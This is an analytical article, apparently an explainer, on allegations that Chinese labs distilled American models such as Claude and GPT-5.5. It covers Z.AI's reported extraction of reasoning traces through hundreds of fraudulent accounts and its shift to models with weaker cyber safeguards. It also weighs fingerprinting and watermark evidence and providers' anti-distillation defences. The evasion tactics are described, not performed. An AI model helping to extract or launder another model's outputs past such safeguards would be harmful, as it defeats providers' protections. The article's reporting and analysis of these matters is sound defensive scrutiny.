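In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3 and claimed the model rivalled Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 in cyber defence. The company said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

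It also postponed publishing the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. The delay makes sense because the screening and monitoring Z.AI described run on its own servers and would not protect a downloaded copy. The trained refusals would remain in the weights, but a skilled user could train them away. The ability to find flaws for repair can also be used to exploit them.

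### GLM-5.3-Flash and Chinese chips

Z.AI tested GLM-5.3-Flash in public before revealing that it had made the model. On 20 August the model appeared as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a coding program that also gives developers access to models. OpenCode offered it free for a week. By 25 August Ox Alpha had processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in seven days on OpenRouter, twice as many as its nearest competitor, a DeepSeek model. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) notes that token counts do not measure how many people used the model or how often it succeeded. A free model also attracts people who would not pay for it.

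Outsiders identified the model's maker before Z.AI did. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, the research firm CTGT sent the model eleven short pieces of text, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji, and counted the tokens in each. Model families divide text into tokens differently, and all eleven counts matched the GLM-5 series. This test can identify a model's developer, but it can't show whether the model was trained on another model's outputs, because a GLM model trained on Claude's answers would still divide text the way other GLM models do.

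Z.AI said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test, at a cost per token comparable to that of Nvidia chips. It did not identify the chips. The claim concerns serving the model, also called inference, which is easier to spread over many chips than training.

To serve a model, the operator loads its finished parameters onto a group of chips, which answers requests. Another group can hold a second copy and work independently, so a fault in one group doesn't stop the other. In a large training run, thousands of chips adjust the same parameters for weeks and have to exchange results after every step, so one slow or faulty chip can delay the rest. Training also takes much more memory. GLM-5's 744 billion parameters occupy about 0.75 terabytes if each is stored in one byte for serving. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12 terabytes, not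 counting the intermediate results of each step.

The August test is therefore good evidence that Z.AI can serve many customers without Nvidia chips, but it is no evidence that the company trained GLM-5.3-Flash without them. Z.AI has trained at least one model entirely on Huawei chips, the image generator GLM-Image, released in January 2026. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, and training it was a far smaller undertaking than training a flagship language model. The difference between training and serving matters less in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating attempts at tasks. This is the same work as serving, so Z.AI could move that part of post-training to Chinese chips first.

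### What the agencies allege

In a single sentence, the agencies accuse Z.AI of having taken billions of tokens from two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by the middle of 2026 for chain-of-thought reasoning. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) and SecureWorld both report the charge in these terms. The agencies do not name any GLM model trained on the data or give a starting date. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only in April 2026, and Opus 4.8 came out after Opus 4.7, which dates from the middle of that month, so any tokens Z.AI took from these two models were taken within a few months.

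### Anthropic's account of the reasoning traces

Anthropic describes a campaign against the same Claude model, for the same purpose and at about the same time. It says Zhipu spent ten days in June 2026 extracting Opus 4.8's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts, then sent the recorded reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned for training GLM models.

Cleaning is useful because raw reasoning is untidy. On the question about the draining tank, a model might start with the wrong volume, correct the mistake, mention a formatting instruction and only then reach 12 minutes. A developer may prefer a version that keeps the useful steps in a consistent layout. Claude can produce that version quickly and is well suited to following its own reasoning.

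Anthropic counted about 770,000 exchanges through Zhipu's cleaning program in those ten days. It attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same period, most of them for cleaning distilled outputs. In all, it counted over 3.4 million exchanges from Zhipu in 17 days of June and July. If the ten days fall within the 17, Zhipu's traffic averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day at first and fewer than 60,000 a day in the remaining week. Traffic may have fallen because Anthropic closed the accounts or because Zhipu had got what it wanted.

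The 3.4 million figure overstates how many separate pieces of reasoning Zhipu obtained, because so many of the exchanges were for cleaning and the same trace could pass through Claude more than once. Zhipu also had Claude judge other models' outputs, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Anthropic thinks the company probably used the results throughout its training process.

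These figures make the agencies' "billions of tokens" plausible. If each of the 770,000 exchanges yielded one trace, an average of 2,600 tokens per trace would total two billion from Claude alone. A reasoning model can easily write a trace that long on a hard problem.

The agencies and Anthropic agree more closely about Z.AI than about the other companies, but their accounts may not be independent. The agencies seem to have used Anthropic's findings elsewhere. SecureWorld notes that they describe MiniMax moving its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had published in February. The agencies may also have learned about Opus 4.8 from Anthropic. The claim about GPT-5.5 must have come from elsewhere, such as OpenAI or the agencies' own intelligence, because Anthropic cannot see requests to a competitor's model.

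### Which GLM model could have used the data

GLM-5.2 probably did not benefit from the traffic that Anthropic counted, because Z.AI released the model on 13 June. A run of 17 consecutive days spanning June and July could not have begun before 15 June. Anthropic does not say that the days were consecutive, but even if the ten-day extraction began on 1 June, Z.AI would have had only a few days to clean the traces, train on them and test the result.

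GPT-5.5 is a more plausible source for GLM-5.2. It had been available for at least six weeks, long enough to collect answers and use them in supervised fine-tuning. But the agencies do not say when Z.AI collected its GPT-5.5 data, and no public evidence connects that data with GLM-5.2. Z.AI could also have used older Claude models. Anthropic did not accuse the company in February, which may mean there was no earlier campaign or that Anthropic had not found one.

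GLM-5.3 fits much better because it came out about two months after the June extraction and roughly six weeks after the start of July. That was enough time to fine-tune the model on Claude's reasoning and then do some reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in late August, could have used the same examples or learned from GLM-5.3 itself.

GLM-5.2, which caused so much excitement in June, therefore came out before most or all of the traffic Anthropic counted. Attributing the model's quality to distillation would require evidence from earlier in the year, and neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published any for Z.AI.

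### The campaign to copy hacking skills

Anthropic connects a second campaign more directly with GLM-5.3. It says that shortly before the model's release, Zhipu's researchers turned public databases of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Zhipu then collected solutions from the best model of another American lab, which Anthropic does not name, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them.

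A program can check whether a solver has found the flag, but the solver may have found it by luck or through a mistake in the challenge. A second model can act as a judge and pick out the solutions whose reasoning is sound, which make better examples for a student model.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to use Fable. The attempts probably took place in July, because Fable was switched off for most of June. Anthropic says Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempts less productive, and that Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and the rival lab's model because they considered the protections there weaker. Anthropic must have seen the employees discuss their reasons, perhaps in requests to Claude. Anthropic benefits commercially from presenting Fable as safer than a competitor's best model, but it also concedes that its own Opus 4.6 was easier to use.

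If Anthropic is right, part of GLM-5.3's skill in cybersecurity came from an American model. That part probably did not come directly from Mythos 5, the model Z.AI chose for comparison, because Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, when Z.AI was cautious about releasing the weights, it may have been delaying the release of abilities it had obtained by looking for the American model with the weakest safeguards.

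### The delay of GLM-5.5

Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, according to Constantin's summary of the report. One of them blamed the delay partly on stronger safeguards against distillation. The company is now aiming for the end of the year, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The new rule on overseas computing could push the release to early 2027 or later.

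The explanation about safeguards fits what is known of Z.AI's methods. Anthropic's restriction on editing conversations, introduced with Fable 5.1, applies to new API accounts. A company that works through hundreds of short-lived accounts nearly always has new ones, so the restriction would affect it more than it would an established customer.

Still, the explanation comes from one anonymous person, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5, and developers often miss their dates when they enlarge a model that much. The company had also been short of computing power since at least February. The overseas rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably did not cause the missed date, though it could prolong the delay. Z.AI has partly switched on a data centre with Chinese chips, which may help it train the model if the chips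 work as well for training as they do for serving.

In June Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X that Z.AI could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. If he meant GLM-5.5, the delay leaves the company almost no time to spare in keeping that promise.

### Z.AI's silence and its shareholders

Z.AI does not appear to have responded publicly to the agencies or Anthropic, but the Chinese government has. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that on 9 September foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". Neither statement addressed the 273 accounts or the cleaning of Claude's reasoning.

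In July several media outlets reported that Z.AI had withdrawn the regulatory filing for its mainland share sale. The company quickly denied this through the Hong Kong exchange, calling the reports seriously inconsistent with the facts and possibly malicious, according to 可杨 (2026), in *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*. Z.AI said it had completed the preparatory coaching by investment banks that Chinese regulators require, and promised further announcements on the share sale.

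Z.AI does not seem to have made a similar announcement about distillation after the September accusations, but its silence is not an admission. A detailed denial might require the company to describe its training data, whereas the July report concerned a fact that anyone could check on the regulator's website. Its lawyers may also have decided that an advisory without penalties did not require a disclosure. But the accusation matters to the company's prospects, because Z.AI sells to developers abroad and may now be finding American models harder to copy. The prospectus for the mainland listing should have to address such risks, and it would be the most likely place for shareholders to learn how the company accounts for its training data.

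## How much the companies' models owe to US models

The agencies claim that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development. A proper test would be to train a model such as Qwen 3.7 twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. Only Alibaba could do that for Qwen, and none of the six companies appears to have published such an experiment. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, starting with the volume of traffic.

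### The traffic on one scale

Anthropic's September counts cover periods of different lengths, so the table converts them to daily averages, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days. The last column shows how long each company would need, at its average rate, to reach 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period | Average per day | Time to reach 800,000 |
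|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | 92 days | 1.6 million | 12 hours |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days | 860,000 | 22 hours |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | 92 days | 250,000 | 3 days |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days | 200,000 | 4 days |

The averages for DeepSeek and Z.AI are the least reliable, because they cover short periods that may have been peaks. Alibaba's traffic, for example, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost twice its average. If DeepSeek sent nothing outside its 14 days, its average over the full 92 days would be about 130,000 a day, half of Moonshot's. Anthropic has not published figures for the other 78 days, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether DeepSeek or Moonshot used Claude more.

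A count of exchanges also doesn't show what a company trained on. In an agentic task each step is usually a separate exchange, so a hundred exchanges may yield one training example. Some requests yield none. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Developers also discard answers that fail their checks, and Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had.

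Counting a lab's traffic can also understate how much it took from US models, because a lab can train on answers it never requested. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic could easily miss such transcripts in its count. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax wanted the customers' exchanges as training data.

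Comparisons between the companies do not suggest that the one with the most answers from US models ends up with the best model. Alibaba had more than six times as many exchanges as Moonshot. Yet in Alibaba's own published results, its Qwen4-Max did much worse than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, despite coming out more than three weeks later. Anthropic counted only about 400,000 exchanges from Xiaomi, over 20 days in the spring, but *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was among the strong models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. These comparisons are rough, since the companies differ in model size, computing power and skill, and extra examples probably add less and less.

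### Tokens in pretraining and post-training

The agencies' "billions of tokens" is a tiny amount compared with pretraining data. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion would be 0.07% of that. Anthropic's counts suggest the true total is much higher. At roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange, the 190 million exchanges in the table would come to 190 billion tokens, split among four companies. That total is still only 1.3% of V3's pretraining data.

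Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. StepFun's 871,000 fine-tuning examples for Step 3.5 Flash came to 7.2 billion tokens. If R1's 800,000 examples were about as long, they came to roughly 6.6 billion tokens, or 0.045% of V3's pretraining data. So "billions of tokens" would be a negligible share of pretraining data but could make up an entire fine-tuning set.

A small fine-tuning set can have a large effect because pretraining already supplies most of the necessary knowledge. The pretraining data included both careful and careless solutions to problems like the one about the draining tank, so the model may continue a new problem in either manner. Fine-tuning makes the careful manner far more probable, which takes much less data than teaching the model arithmetic.

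Experiments on smaller models show how strong the effect of distillation can be. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. For example, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The Qwen model's score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, rose from about 27% to 50%. That is only seven more correct answers, since the contest has 30 problems, but 1,000 examples is very little training data.

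DeepSeek's researchers made a more direct comparison when they introduced R1, training another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model scored 47% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone, and about 73% when it was instead fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples from R1's development, which took far less computing. They concluded that distillation from a stronger model was efficient and effective, but that going beyond the current limits might still require better pretrained models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

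That result, which comes from one of the accused companies, is good evidence that distillation saves effort, but it is weaker evidence about flagship models. The student model was about a twentieth the size of R1 and much less capable, so it had a lot of room to improve. Kimi K3 is far larger and was already close to the best American models on some tests, so training on another model's answers would probably have improved it less.

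A stronger teacher doesn't always help, either. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. A model trained on its own selected answers scored the same as one trained on answers from the more advanced DeepSeek model. The researchers work for CTGT, which sells models for finance, and the result covers only financial reasoning. Still, it shows that part of the apparent gain from a teacher can come from selecting good examples, which a company can do with its own model's answers.

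The type of text matters as well as the amount. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models for coding and defensive security. Students that learned from a model's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that distilled reasoning can also help in areas such as biology and hacking, even when the examples contain little about them. Both companies have a commercial interest in keeping their models' reasoning hidden, but their findings help explain why DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI would take so much trouble to recover Claude's full reasoning.

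### Traces of one model in another

A model trained on another model's answers may contradict its official identity, for instance by naming the wrong developer. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek's V3 gave suspicious replies most often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave almost none.

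The researchers also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, not far below the 4.24 for another version of GPT-4o. Doubao scored 3.72, close to the 3.63 for Meta's Llama 3.1, so Chinese developers' models did not all resemble GPT-4o to the same degree.

In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of the text-detection company Copyleaks trained three classifiers to recognise writing by four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They accepted a match only when all three classifiers agreed. On texts from these families, 99.88% of the accepted matches were correct. When they tested models from outside the four families, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek-R1's texts to OpenAI.

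The same test found almost no match for Microsoft's Phi-4, and for 99.3% of its texts the classifiers did not agree. Yet Microsoft had openly used OpenAI's GPT-4 models to help produce Phi-4's training data. The method can therefore miss a model known to have been trained on another model's output. It may have missed Phi-4 because Microsoft rewrote and filtered the text so heavily. A lack of similar wording doesn't prove that a company didn't use distillation, and a close match may have causes other than systematic distillation.

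In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how the resemblance arises. They trained a classifier to tell which of five models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, one from Meta and one from Google, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. This made the two models' writing so similar that a classifier trained to tell them apart was right only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

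The main rival explanation is that a model can acquire ChatGPT's habits from public data, even if its developer never sends OpenAI a request. The ChatGPT conversations in that experiment came from a public dataset. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation for the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data, and American companies have had the same problem. In December 2023 Grok refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that the company had accidentally picked some up in its training data. In the same month users found that Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, sometimes claimed to be a model from the Chinese company Baidu, though few people would conclude from this that Google had built Gemini by distilling Baidu's model.

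Similar wording can also come from similar aims. Most companies train their assistants to be polite, organised and thorough, and there are only so many ways to write a correct solution to a mathematics problem. These explanations account less well for the differences between Chinese models. ByteDance had access to the same public web as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Doubao showed far fewer signs of GPT-4o. But ByteDance may have filtered its data more carefully, so this difference does not prove that the others used OpenAI's API.

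The three studies from 2025 are also limited because they tested models released before any of the traffic Anthropic has counted. They offer some support for the suspicion that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, directly or indirectly, before it released R1, but they provide no evidence about Claude's contribution to Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.7.

Mistaken identity may be a poor test for newer models, since a developer can easily remove the teacher's name from the training examples. Other traits may not carry over at all. Yu and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 76 pairs of questions, each made up of a politically sensitive question about China and a similar one that was not sensitive. Its answers to the sensitive questions were about 45 points more censored. Models trained on its financial answers were no more censored than the American model they started from. Those answers may have contained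 little censorship to copy, but an investigator who looked only for DeepSeek's censorship would have missed the distillation.

A provider could get much better evidence by marking its replies to suspicious accounts. It would slightly change their wording according to a secret pattern that readers don't notice, then test whether the Chinese model favors the same pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) detected training on marked text with high confidence even when that text made up only 5% of the fine-tuning data. If the mark appeared only in those replies, AI-written text on the web could not explain such a result. Following the agencies' advice to "subtly alter responses" would make such a test possible, but no American company appears to have published one for any of the six companies.

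### The main reason or one factor

In a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published in November 2026, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation "the main reason" Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The two sides disagree mostly about degree, since distillation could be the largest of several causes. All three sources spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement.

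The argument for a large effect starts with the gap in computing power. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. Yet Chinese models had been only about seven months behind US models on average since 2023. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers stayed so close. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, likewise calls it "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

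Both of these statements are weaker than the official's "main reason" and the agencies' "critical core". The national shares are a poor guide to individual companies because they include chips used to serve customers as well as those used to train models, and because Moonshot rents much of its computing abroad. A developer a few months behind also saves a great deal without distilling anything, because it can read published research and knows which goals are achievable.

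By contrast, 佘宗明 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot put it in the lead. The article quotes Moonshot as attributing K3's progress mainly to its original architecture. DeepSeek's engineering also supports 佘宗明's argument. But, as in the dispute over K3, an original architecture does not rule out training on another model's answers.

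Published papers provide some of the most concrete evidence, because researchers describe their own methods in them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. The paper shows that researchers at one of the six companies trained models on the output of US models. This use was limited to adding languages to small models, and does not make GPT-4 central to Qwen's development.

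Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did something similar with Qwen2.5-72B, one of Alibaba's larger open models. In work published in November 2024, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and trained the model further on the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times.

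This evidence supports the view that distillation had a large effect in particular areas, such as coding, tool use and written reasoning, and probably saved the companies considerable time. It does not support the agencies' stronger claim. Distillation cannot explain the models' pretraining or architecture, and without it the companies could still have improved them by reinforcement learning, though more slowly and at greater cost. Nobody has measured how much longer this would have taken.

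### The safeguards of autumn 2026

American providers cut the supply of their models' answers to distillers in the autumn of 2026, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether the Chinese companies depended on those answers. If they did, their progress should slow. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says that "early evidence" pointed to a fall of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvested. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a version of the figure that covers only reasoning tokens, of which distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer than before.

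Moonshot averaged 250,000 exchanges a day in the summer. If its useful data fell in the same proportion, a 90% cut, at the low end of that range, would leave 25,000 a day, enough to collect 800,000 examples in about a month. A 99% cut would leave 2,500 a day, and the same collection would take most of a year. Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects, so if a lab moved to accounts Anthropic had not recognised, or bought more transcripts from resellers, the amount it collected would seem to fall by more than it really did.

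Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after Anthropic's announcement. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher (58), while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into time. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

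| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, about three months. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so its increase from 64 days over the previous 29 days isn't evidence that the safeguards were working. The lag was only 52 days when K3.1 Pro launched on 23 October and customers could already use it through the API. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached these scores privately before releasing a model, which would make the true lag longer.

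Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026, as measured by its own index. Estimates also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are not public, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. This difference is consistent with the State Department's claim that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests. It is equally consistent with developers preparing their models for well-known tests, which they can do without distilling another model.

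K3.1 Pro appears to weaken the agencies' case. 佘宗明 writes that critics took the lull in major releases after K3, when American companies were tightening their defences, as proof that Chinese models depended on distillation. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap on Artificial Analysis' index from 12 points to 3. The article calls it the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. It somewhat exaggerates the lull by saying that Chinese developers had released only smaller, faster models since late July. But Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek released V4-Pro in August.

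The counterexample is weaker than it looks because most of K3.1 Pro dates from before the cut. Franzen describes it as a post-trained version of K3, which Moonshot had finished pretraining by July. Moonshot also had months of Claude's answers saved from before the autumn, which it could have used in September and October while collecting very little new data.

OpenAI's defences came later still. In its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented this work on 20 November, four weeks after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reportedly used GPT-6 Astra, the more vulnerable model, for K3.1 Pro. If so, K3.1 Pro shows only how Moonshot performs with less of Claude's reasoning, not how it performs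 without American reasoning.

Moonshot has also reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models, so the supply may have changed more than it shrank. One release is a small sample, and the lag depends on when companies choose to publish. It would have looked quite different if Moonshot had waited until December or Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a month earlier.

Models that a company both pretrains and post-trains after November 2026 would make a better test. Moonshot's K4 and Z.AI's late GLM-5.5 come closest, but the American rule on overseas computing took effect at almost the same time as the safeguards, so either could explain a delay. Comparing the two companies may help to separate the effects. The safeguards affect both, but the rule should hurt Moonshot more because it depends more on computing rented abroad. If Z.AI falls behind by as much as Moonshot, the safeguards are the more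 likely explanation, unless Z.AI's Chinese chips caused its delay.
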